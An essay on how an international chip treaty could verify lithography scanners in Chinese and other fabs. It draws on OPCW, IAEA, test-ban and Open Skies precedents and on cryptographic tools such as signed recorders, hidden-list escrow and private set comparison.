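An ASML engineer knows how to examine a scanner in a Shanghai fab but has legal and commercial reasons not to disclose anything else in the room. On an accompanied visit, an international inspector with no commercial interests in China joins the service call. The engineer repairs the machine and answers questions about it, while the inspector decides what to report to the treaty body.

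Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres, where an inspector could watch an operator replace a failed chip inside a sealed and monitored unit. They say researchers still need to find out how much this would slow maintenance. The procedure below is a sketch, because there is no chip treaty under which to test the idea. It borrows most of its rules from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants.

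### From the service call to the signed report

Whenever a fab called ASML to service a scanner, ASML would tell the treaty body, which would decide by lottery whether to send inspectors with the engineers. But a fab could call ASML only for scanners it was willing to show inspectors, and scanners in storage don't need repairs. The treaty body would therefore also visit declared scanners chosen at random, whether or not they needed service. The OPCW already chooses which plants to inspect with an algorithm that weighs each plant's risk and the time since its last inspection, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for British firms.

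Even a modest random sample would be a strong deterrent. Suppose China declares 350 immersion scanners but has secretly moved ten. If inspectors ask to see 70 of the 350, chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing ten.

The OPCW gives most chemical plants five days' notice of an inspection. That would be short enough for a random check on a scanner's location, because moving a scanner and getting it running again takes weeks. But a fab can't wait five days for a repair after a breakdown. At ASML's figure for a stopped machine, even an hour's wait for the inspector would cost more than €60,000. The engineer would have to be allowed to start the repair without the inspector, and the treaty body would need inspectors living near the main fabs. If one fab kept having emergencies that inspectors couldn't reach in time, the treaty body could make extra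 random visits there.

When the inspector arrives, Chinese officials check the inspector's identity and equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may turn away any device that isn't on an agreed list, which would be a useful protection given UNSCOM's use of hidden antennas. Fab staff then brief the inspector on the fab's layout and safety rules. Chinese officials may accompany the inspector as long as they don't cause delays.

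The inspector reads the scanner's serial number and notes which bay it is in. Since somebody could move the serial plate to another machine, the inspector also picks several major parts from ASML's build record and asks the engineer to read out their numbers. Some won't match in a fab that uses grey-market parts, so the treaty would have to specify how many matches are enough.

The engineer then does the repair. Under the IAEA's model agreements (2026), inspectors may not run a plant or give orders to its staff, but they can ask the operator to carry out a task. An inspector who wanted to know whether the scanner worked would ask the fab to expose a wafer. As under the OPCW's rule, plant staff or state officials would take any photographs, the inspectors would decide whether they showed what was needed, and each side would keep a copy.

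The engineer signs a document that covers only the condition of the machine, and the inspector signs a separate one containing the findings. A Chinese official countersigns the findings to confirm receipt, which doesn't imply agreement. In the OPCW's procedure, this happens within 24 hours of the inspection. The state can later add written comments to the final report, and inspectors who disagree with each other can attach their own observations.

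| Statement | Who makes it | How the inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|
| This scanner is in this bay | Inspector | Reads the plate and any seal from an earlier visit |
| It is the machine that ASML delivered | Engineer | Compares part numbers with ASML's build record |
| It works | Inspector | Watches the fab expose a wafer |
| Nobody has used it since the last visit | Inspector | Examines a seal on the opening where wafers go in |
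| Nobody has upgraded it | Engineer | Can check very little without a second engineer |
| These rooms contain no other scanners | Inspector | Walks through them with a floor plan |

The OPCW sorts the discrepancies its inspectors find into three grades, which would also work well for inspections of scanners. It asks a state to correct small errors, such as a wrong company name, in its next declaration. An undeclared plant becomes an "issue requiring further attention". If inspectors couldn't see enough rooms or records to reach a conclusion, they record an "uncertainty". Uncertainties are very rare, and the UK government warns companies that an uncertainty suggests to every other member that the country isn't complying. For scanners, the equivalents of the three grades would be a mistyped serial number, a scanner missing from its bay and a locked room.

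If the discrepancy remained, the head of the treaty body would ask the state for an explanation and then refer the matter to a council of the parties. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state take most disputes to three arbitrators, but not a finding by the board that the agency can't verify compliance. A chip treaty should copy that exception, because otherwise a state could keep a damaging finding in arbitration for years.

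This procedure would make it much easier to report an undeclared scanner in the next bay. The engineer doesn't have to mention it, because the inspector can see it too. China might still suspect the engineer of pointing it out, so inspectors should routinely list every scanner in every room they enter. Anyone who wanted to buy silence would have to corrupt both the engineer and the inspector, and the inspector's employer has no Chinese sales to lose.

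### The inspectors' status

OPCW inspectors are full-time international staff who travel on United Nations passports. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to refuse any proposed inspector, without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but once it has notice of a visit, it can't remove anyone from that team. If a state refuses so many people that the work suffers, the OPCW's council takes up the matter. Under similar rules, Beijing could quietly exclude a former American intelligence officer, but it couldn't remove inspectors from a team after learning of a visit and guessing its purpose.

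Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have much the same immunity as diplomats. The state can't arrest them or open their papers, and their protection for official acts continues after they leave. An ASML engineer has no such immunity. Making the engineer an official inspector wouldn't easily solve this, because the convention forbids inspectors to do professional or commercial work for personal profit in the country they are inspecting, and a paid repair job would probably break that rule. A chip treaty would need a separate status for engineers, with immunity at least for the answers they give to the inspector.

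### What earlier treaties chose

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral cases. An international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases, compared with 4.9% of bilateral ones. The researchers argue that mutual inspections are manageable between two states but hard to coordinate among many, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled largely on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

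The multilateral figure is based on few cases. If every mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, the percentages fit 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of which used institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of which did. Some of those 18 probably involve the same inspectors. Baker's study of nuclear arms control lists six non-proliferation treaties, all of which rely on the IAEA. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms didn't use institutional inspectors.

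The counts show only what negotiators chose. Baker's review of track records gives some evidence of whether those choices worked. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Its strongest system, which gave inspectors wider access, has had no known major failures. The same agency employed the inspectors under both systems, so the difference can't be due to who employed them.

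It is also unclear which group a chip treaty would belong to. The main rivals would be the United States and China, as in a bilateral treaty, but the scanners come from the Netherlands and Japan, and many of the most advanced ones are in Taiwan. The treaty would also require the two rivals to accept inspections that have mostly applied to other countries. For nuclear inspections, the IAEA asks states without nuclear weapons to accept all the measures in its stronger protocol if they sign it, while the recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which ones to accept.

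Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, which relies on an intermediary such as a national regulator. The inspecting state will tend to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, while the inspected state will tend to prefer indirect verification because the intermediary can shield its secrets. A report from ASML alone would be indirect, since the company would be the intermediary. When an international inspector visits with a vendor engineer, verification is direct for what the inspector sees but indirect for anything only the engineer can judge.

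They take no position on whether an international body is desirable. They think it would be most valuable for complicated procedures among three or more states, and they note that it must be open enough for its members to trust it without leaking what it learns. Accompanied visits seem complicated enough to need such a body. Someone has to run the lottery, train the inspectors and keep the files, and neither the United States nor China would let the other do it.

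Setting up such a body could take a long time. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If a chip inspectorate took as long, Chinese-built scanners might be common by the time it started work, and ASML's records might be much less complete. Baker advises beginning with a limited system and strengthening it later, as the nuclear powers did. A trial at one willing fab in each country would be a reasonable start.

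### Where the arrangement could break down

#### An inspector who can't contradict the engineer

ASML's EUV engineers train for almost a year. An inspector with a few weeks' training won't be able to tell whether an engineer who says a scanner is waiting for a part is telling the truth or covering for the fab.

The IAEA has the same difficulty with nuclear operators, who know their plants far better than its inspectors do. The inspectors take their own measurements, check that the operator's instruments read correctly, and keep duplicates of the samples they watch the operator take. The OPCW goes further and requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves a site. The closest equivalent for scanners is to have a second engineer, perhaps a retired one, look at the same machine on a later visit without seeing the first engineer's statement.

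Asking questions that don't require expertise would help even more. If a fab says that a scanner will be idle for six months, the inspector can put a seal on the opening where wafers go in, and anyone can see later whether the seal is broken. Some questions, such as how much an upgrade has improved a scanner's precision, will still need an expert. The inspection report should attribute those answers to the vendor and not present them as the inspector's own findings.

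#### A visit that the vendor's government can stop

If the US or Dutch government banned servicing, engineers would stop making service calls and inspectors could no longer accompany them. The treaty should give inspectors a right of entry that doesn't depend on the engineer. If the engineer couldn't come, the inspector would go alone and do the checks that need only a plate, a seal and a floor plan. The treaty body could also keep a list of qualified engineers from several countries, though anyone opening an ASML scanner would probably still need ASML's software and parts.

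China would have more reason to admit inspectors if they came with engineers to repair its tools. The parties could use this as an incentive by guaranteeing service to any fab that accepted inspectors, so Beijing would lose that service if it shut them out. But the United States would have to give up its power to cut off servicing, a power that supporters of the MATCH Act want to use more. If Congress refused, accompanied visits would last only as long as American policy allowed.

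#### Leaked recipes

A fab's most valuable secrets include its recipes, the settings and sequence of steps that give it a good yield. An inspector in the lithography hall could read some of these off a screen, or work out the fab's output from the stacks of wafers. Inspectors would also visit Intel and other American fabs, so American companies would share China's worry about this. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

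The usual remedy is managed access, which lets a site hide what inspectors don't need to see. According to the UK guide, a company can put away papers, log off computers, cover equipment and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also let inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of seeing them all. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that they have erased their hard drives. The IAEA lets states keep especially sensitive design documents on site, where inspectors can read them but not take them away. The agency can also draw a boundary around a secret step in a process and measure only what crosses it. The US Code generally puts financial data off limits during IAEA visits.

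In a fab, managed access could mean switching off process screens, covering wafer carriers and marking out a route. Under the IAEA's rules, it must not prevent inspectors from doing what is needed to rule out undeclared activity. A fab could cover a machine as large as a scanner with a sheet, but it would have to lift the sheet far enough for the inspector to read the plate. The UK guide also warns companies that using these methods routinely arouses suspicion.

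The treaty would also have to specify who sees the results. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, except for specific information it gives to its board. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty whose technical body would share information about large AI training runs with the United States and China, to help each country do its own checking. For fabs, the IAEA's rule seems safer. Both governments could receive the serial number, the place and the date, while everything else stayed in the treaty body's files.

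The inspector's presence could even protect the fab's secrets somewhat. Today an engineer can write down whatever they like during a repair. An inspector could make sure that the engineer left with only the notes the job required, although the engineer could still remember other details.

#### An inspectorate full of former ASML staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect pay to be one of the main problems in staffing for AI inspectors in general. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap is probably much smaller for people who repair scanners. The harder problem is that almost everyone who can work on scanners learned at a vendor or a fab. Most applicants would be former ASML employees, and they might own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back.

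A treaty body couldn't bar former ASML staff from inspecting ASML machines, because almost all the immersion scanners it would inspect are ASML's. It could make them sell their ASML shares, keep them away from fabs they used to serve, and pair each of them with someone who had maintained scanners for a Chinese fab. Beijing and Washington would both need to show some restraint in rejecting inspectors. If Beijing refused everyone from ASML and Washington refused everyone from SMIC, the inspectorate would have almost no experts left.

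The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives expertise away. A similar limit for scanner inspectors could also make them less independent, because people who know they must leave will think about their next employer, which would often be a vendor. It would be better to give inspectors longer contracts and to pay them for a period after they leave, during which they couldn't work for a vendor.

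The treaty body could probably afford to send inspectors with vendor engineers because it wouldn't need many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as usable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Suppose each check takes two inspectors two days, each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, and the rest of the world has three times as many immersion scanners as China's 350, for a total of 1,400. Checking a random fifth of the scanners every year would then take about 11 inspectors, and checking all of them about 56. The OPCW has around 100 inspectors. Paying 56 people $300,000 each would cost about $17 million a year, well under the price of one new immersion scanner.

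### Inspectors without vendors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring fabs with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits, but gives toolmakers no role. For data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras that show if they have been tampered with and checking the building's design for hidden rooms. Both measures would work in a fab and partly cover the time between inspectors' visits.

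Inspectors working without vendor engineers could do most of what the treaty requires at declared sites. They would want ASML's delivery list and build records, but ASML could provide these without sending anyone to China. No government could then end the inspections by withdrawing engineers. The inspectors could also inspect a fab full of Chinese-made machines, which ASML's staff would have no reason to visit.

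Inspectors without engineers would know less about the machines, since they couldn't open a scanner or judge a repair. A fab might build a convincing shell around an empty frame and attach a genuine nameplate, though it would struggle to expose a wafer with it on request. Inspectors alone are therefore enough to confirm where scanners are. Adding vendor engineers is worth the extra legal and political trouble if the treaty also limits what each scanner may do, or if the parts inside it matter.

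### Teams from both sides' toolmakers

Another option is to abandon neutrality and have experts from each side check the other. Engineers from ASML or Applied Materials would visit Chinese fabs, and engineers from Chinese toolmakers would visit American ones. Each government would have an expert it trusted and, as at Votkinsk, neither would have to treat the other's team as impartial. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI training, in which American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site and a large training run that the treaty allowed would need approval from both.

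Harack and colleagues give a technical reason for both sides to work on the same machine together. If one side takes hardware away to test it, the other may fear tampering, and taking turns doesn't solve this problem. Engineers who examine the hardware together in a shared facility can watch each other, and two engineers working on an open scanner could do the same.

The main difficulty is industrial espionage. Chinese companies are trying to copy ASML's scanners, and a visit to an American fab would let their engineers see newer machines than China has. Some of the explanations given to them during the visit would also need export licences. China could instead send maintenance staff from its fabs. They already know ASML's older machines and don't build competing ones, but they might still pass on what they saw.

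Reciprocal teams also become unwieldy as more countries join. Two countries need only two sets of visits, one in each direction, but eight chipmaking countries inspecting one another would need 56. Reciprocal inspection would be especially awkward for Taiwan, because Taipei would find it hard to accept a team from Beijing. Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States, as Scher and colleagues point out, so an international inspectorate would have a precedent there.

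Chinese engineers would be most useful for checking Chinese-made scanners, since ASML has no build records for them and its engineers have no training on them. An inspector who found an unfamiliar machine in a Shanghai fab would need an engineer from the company that built it to identify it. That engineer would have the same conflicts of interest as ASML's, so the inspector would again need to write the finding.

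## Holding the data jointly

Inspectors who visit a scanner once a year learn little about the months in between. The scanner produces data continuously, but that data goes to the vendor, whose loyalties the parties may doubt. The parties can share records in ways that ensure no party or company can alter, withhold or read them alone. Two earlier agreements used parts of this approach, and both had problems that better technology wouldn't have prevented.

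### From the scanner to the parties

Technicians could fit a small sealed recorder to each declared scanner. Every hour, the recorder would log the scanner's serial number and location, whether it is running, and how many wafers it has printed. This system is hypothetical, but each step uses an established technique.

The recorder signs each entry with a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry came from that recorder and that nobody has changed it since. An alternative is a code based on a secret shared by sender and receiver, but the receiver could then forge entries. Mukhortova compares the two methods for test-ban inspections and points out that only the signature prevents the sender from later denying a message. For this reason, the US Sandia National Laboratories study *Authentication of data for monitoring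 a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for monitoring by many countries.

A signature can be trusted only if its key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted an AI chip's private key could fake the chip's location. Anyone who extracted the key from a scanner's recorder could likewise forge the recorder's data. The parties would also need a trustworthy way to create and distribute keys, as Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* argued for the test-ban network. The recorder could generate its own key while engineers from both sides watch, so that its manufacturer never has a copy.

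Each entry also contains a hash of the one before, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the entry's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. If someone deleted Tuesday's entry, the hash in Wednesday's would no longer match the entry before it. The recorder sends every entry to Beijing, Washington and the treaty body at the same time, so if anyone rewrote the whole log, their version would differ from the copies the others already held.

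Everyone could read the basic facts as soon as they arrived. The recorder would encrypt more sensitive data, such as the wafer count, so that several parties would have to cooperate to read it. One method treats the decryption key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each party a different point on that line. Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one party alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Designers can use curves instead of lines to require three or more parties.

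If there are *n* key holders and it takes *k* of them to read the data, any *k* can read it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block access. If the United States and China are the only holders, each can read everything alone when one key is enough, and each can block everything alone when both are required. Adding the treaty body as a third holder and requiring two keys solves both problems. Adding more countries can bring one of these problems back. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, China and the treaty body each held a key and any three were enough, the United States and its two allies could read Chinese data without the consent of China or the treaty body.

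A joint log would not affect the copy of the data that a vendor already has. If ASML kept its own remote link to the scanner, the log would stop the company from altering or withholding the treaty's records, but American officials could still demand whatever ASML had collected for itself. A recorder that worked independently of that link would at least give ASML no new data.

### The test-ban network

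The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already collects signed data from sensors that its members host. According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90% of these facilities are running. The stations detect shock waves in the ground and sound waves in the ocean and atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive particles.

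The CTBTO certifies each station, and then a local institution operates it under contract. A digital signature in the data stream lets the organisation check that the data is authentic, and detectors on the equipment enclosures reveal tampering. Another Sandia study, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, advised also signing the commands sent to stations and keeping a short-term archive at each one.

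Members receive the data quickly. After North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, they had the first estimates of its size and location in about an hour, before North Korea announced it, according to Physics Today's *A new era of nuclear test verification*.

The network faced a suspected case of interference in August 2019. On 8 August an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed five employees of the state nuclear company. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the two monitoring stations closest to the site went offline two days later, just before any particles from the blast were likely to reach them. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that by 13 August only two of Russia's seven stations for detecting radioactive particles were still sending data. Two more had resumed by 20 August.

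Russian officials blamed communication and network problems. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to stop transmitting independently within days of each other. This makes coincidence implausible, but a single network fault, roughly what Russia described, could have cut off several stations at once. The timing still makes deliberate interference more likely.

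The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of the plume's path and said publicly that his staff were working on the problem with the station operators. But he couldn't make Russia reconnect the stations, because the test-ban treaty hadn't entered into force. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the organisation had no mandate to monitor weapons development.

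So signatures protect against false data but not against missing data. When stations stopped transmitting, every member could at least see which ones had stopped and when. If a scanner's link to ASML failed, only ASML would know. A chip treaty could also use the archive that Sandia recommended. The recorder would keep several months of entries in sealed memory, and a fab that lost its connection would have, say, ten days to restore it and deliver the missing part of the log. If the fab missed that deadline, an inspector would visit.

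The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests from stations in other countries, so a state can't hide an explosion just by switching off its own sensors. A chip treaty couldn't copy this advantage, because a scanner's activity leaves little trace outside the fab.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. Its 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, flew about a hundred missions a year. The treaty's text (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) shows how two states that distrusted each other could produce a photograph that both accepted as genuine.

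The cameras had to be commercially available to all members and could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres. Any member could take part in certifying them. At least two monitors from the observed country were usually on board during a flight, and the aircraft couldn't transmit its data. Afterwards both sides watched the film go into a sealed container, and each could send officials to watch the other develop it. If there were two original negatives, the side that hadn't supplied the aircraft chose which one to keep, so doctoring one in advance would have been risky. Both sides signed a mission report, which went to every member within a week. Any member could request copies of the images.

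*Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) describes similar rules for digital cameras. Experts from both sides supervised the processing and copying, then checked that the operators had erased the raw data. Companies that sell satellite images have acknowledged that no satellite image is as well authenticated, because a single company processes each one.

A member that suspected a sensor of exceeding its certified limits had to tell all the others. The aircraft's owner then had to fix any fault and, on request, demonstrate the sensor's performance on a flight that the members that had raised concerns could join. If that didn't satisfy them, they could take the matter to the treaty's commission. But the commission decided by consensus, so the accused country could block a decision. Under the same rule, a dispute in 2018 over Georgia's refusal to accept Russian flights stopped every member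 from flying for the year.

Certification also gave each country a way to delay the others. The United States took eight months to approve Russia's first digital camera because some American agencies suspected it could gather more than a film camera. In September 2018, 22 members approved a new Russian aircraft, and only the American delegation refused to sign (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says*, 2018). The United States approved it later that month, after what an official called an extensive review (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). If the parties to a chip treaty certified recorders jointly, they should set a deadline and require any country that objected to name a specific fault.

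The disputes that ended American and Russian participation were about where the aircraft could fly and who would see the images, not about whether the images were genuine. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It had also refused flights within ten kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it regards as independent but most countries consider part of Georgia. According to Rammer's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the United States called both restrictions violations, which Russia denied. Russia argued that a 500-kilometre flight could photograph up to 98% of Kaliningrad. Spitzer thinks this was possible only in rare conditions, but that a flight in good weather could probably cover most known military sites there. In 2017 the United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in return.

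President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, and it left that November. Russia then worried that America's allies would keep photographing Russia and pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Its foreign minister had accused Washington of pressing its allies to do this, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). In December 2020 Russia gave the other members ten days to make a legally binding promise to accept its proposed rules on data security and access to their territory. Sixteen European countries refused the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left that December.

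The Netherlands and Japan could stay in a chip treaty after the United States had left. China would then have the same complaint as Russia, that allies could pass treaty data to Washington. The treaty could cancel a departing country's decryption key and forbid the remaining members to share new data with it. But China might not believe the Dutch and Japanese promises, and nobody could recall data that Washington had already read, so the safest protection is to collect very little.

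### Committing to a hidden list

States may hesitate to hand over a complete list of sensitive sites at the start, before they know whether the treaty will last. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that a state commit to the full list immediately but reveal it in stages. Their example is North Korea, which might fear that the United States would use a list of its nuclear sites to choose targets.

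In the scheme, North Korea would divide its map into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. For each point, it would write a short message describing the site there, or recording that there is none, add a long random number, and hash the result. A computer would combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this until a single hash remained. North Korea would publish only that hash, which fits on a piece of paper.

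To reveal one site, North Korea would publish that site's message and the 18 or so hashes that connect it to the top. Anyone could recalculate the chain and confirm that the message belonged to the original list, without learning anything about other sites. Inspectors would then visit the site to check the description. A message can also contain a further locked message, so North Korea could reveal a site's location first and its stock of warheads later.

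The escrow also helps inspectors look for undeclared sites. If the United States suspected a place, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the message for that point. If the message described a site, inspectors could wait for the planned visit. If the message listed nothing there, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to prove it. Leaving a site off the list would therefore be a considerable risk.

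China and the United States could each commit in this way to a list of scanners before agreeing on all the inspection rules. ASML could separately commit to its delivery records. Then none of them could quietly change its records after seeing the others'. Inspectors could use random numbers from a public source to choose which entries to open. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests a similar method for choosing which missile silos a state must show to be empty.

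The escrow would have to stay secure as code-breaking improves. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a once-common method. A state might be able to use a similar weakness to prepare two lists that fit the same commitment. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash methods so that the result stays secure as long as one of them does. China and the United States could then each contribute a method they trusted.

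### Ten scanners and nine declarations

For example, ASML might have serviced ten scanners in a country that has declared nine. The treaty body would want to find the tenth without seeing either full list. ASML may not want to reveal all its customers' machines, and the country may not want to reveal which of its sites have scanners.

If each side hashed its serial numbers and compared the results, nine hashes would match and one of ASML's would be left over, but the serial numbers might not stay secret. Philippe and colleagues note that hashes hide only what outsiders can't guess. If a serial number consists of one of 20 model codes and four digits, there are only 200,000 possibilities. An ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a second and recover the serial numbers on both lists. Even with a deliberately slow hash that took a second per guess, one processor could try them all in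 little more than two days.

Adding random numbers, as in the escrow, prevents the guessing but also the comparison. If ASML and the country added different random numbers, the same scanner would have two different hashes. If they added the same numbers, each could guess the other's list again.

Cryptographers solve this with private set comparison. One version works like two padlocks that the parties can put on in either order:

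1. ASML converts each of its ten serial numbers into a number with a public formula. It then raises each result to a secret power, shuffles the list and sends it to the country.
2. The country raises ASML's ten numbers to a secret power of its own and passes them to the treaty body in the same order.
3. The country puts its own nine serial numbers through the same formula, raises them to its secret power and sends them to ASML. ASML raises them to its power and passes them to the treaty body.
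4. The treaty body compares the two lists. It finds nine matches and sees that, for example, the seventh number on ASML's list has no partner.

The arithmetic works because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Suppose the formula turns one scanner's serial number into 2, ASML's secret power is 3, the country's is 5, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. ASML sends 2³ = 8, and the country raises it to 8⁵, which leaves 16. The country sends 2⁵, which leaves 9, and ASML raises that to 9³, which also leaves 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody can practically work out ASML's secret power from the number it sends, so guessing serial numbers doesn't help.

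The treaty body then asks ASML which scanner was seventh on its list. To check the answer, the country raises that scanner's serial number to its power, and ASML then raises the result to its own. The final result must equal the number that had no match.

| Method | Does it find the tenth scanner? | What else leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the lists openly | Yes | Everything |
| Hash the serial numbers | Yes | Everything, after a second of guessing |
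| Hash them with separate random numbers | No | Only the length of each list |
| Private set comparison | Yes | The length of each list; ASML also learns that the country declared the other nine |

The comparison works only if both sides submit honest lists. ASML could leave out the tenth scanner to protect a customer, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the omission. This would be harder if ASML had to commit each delivery record when the machine shipped, because it would have to decide to lie years before it knew which scanner the country would hide. The country could also cheat by including the tenth scanner in the comparison but not in the declaration inspectors used. A vendor working for Washington could add thousands of guessed serial numbers to see which ones matched. The treaty body would need to fix the length of each list in advance and have both sides open a few random entries.

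A large quantum computer could break this version of the method and expose old lists, so a long-lasting treaty would need a newer version. The parties might not need the secrecy if they already give the treaty body every declared scanner's serial number and location, because ASML could then check that list against its own records. Private comparison is most useful early, while the declarations are still in escrow, or when a vendor won't hand over its customer records.

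### Hardware that rivals can both check

All of these methods depend on a recording device, and neither China nor the United States would trust one built by the other in its fabs. Researchers have the same problem with AI chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests not relying on the chip alone. Security features inside a chip could reveal the most about its use, but the parties would have to trust the chip's supplier. The alternative is a separate device, vetted by both sides, that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with what the owner declared. Some versions could work with existing chips.

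Harack and colleagues similarly propose building narrow, single-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could analyse confidential data without revealing it. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable. Neither proposal is ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

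A scanner recorder should be considerably easier, because it would only have to count wafers and sign short messages. It could use simple, old chips, and each side could take apart a random sample from every batch. Alternatively, each scanner could have two recorders, one built in China and one in the United States, and any difference between their logs would be a reason for a visit. Each side would still want to inspect the other's device for hidden transmitters.

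The recorder shouldn't be able to stop the scanner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Chinese fabs worry about remote shutdown, so they would more easily accept a recorder with no control over the scanner.

### False records and missing ones

A signature proves which recorder produced an entry, but not that the entry is true. A fab could feed the recorder false signals, or attach it to a dummy machine and move the real scanner elsewhere. Every party would then hold an authentic copy of a false record. Sensors that measure different things, such as the scanner's power use and the movement of its wafer stage, would make the deception harder because the fab would have to fake consistent readings for all of them.

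Vendors and fabs would also argue about who owns the data, because diagnostic data reveals both how the vendor's machine works and how the fab makes chips. Either side could go to court to stop the data from leaving, and China's limits on data exports would be another obstacle. The treaty could avoid most of this argument by listing the few facts that every vendor and fab must let the recorder report, without deciding who owns the rest.

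An alarm would only show the parties where to look. The tenth scanner might be in an undeclared fab, but the country might also have scrapped it, sold it or mistyped its serial number. Someone would have to check in person, probably an inspector on an accompanied visit. The treaty would need to guarantee that visit in advance, since a state with something to hide could agree to full data-sharing and then refuse entry.

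If Washington or The Hague ended servicing, ASML's records would stop growing and its remote link might stop working. An independent recorder could continue for a while, but batteries and sensors fail, and a fab that had lost its service engineers would have less reason to let technicians in to replace them. If the fab kept the scanner running with Chinese parts, it would also gradually become a different machine from the one the recorder was fitted to.
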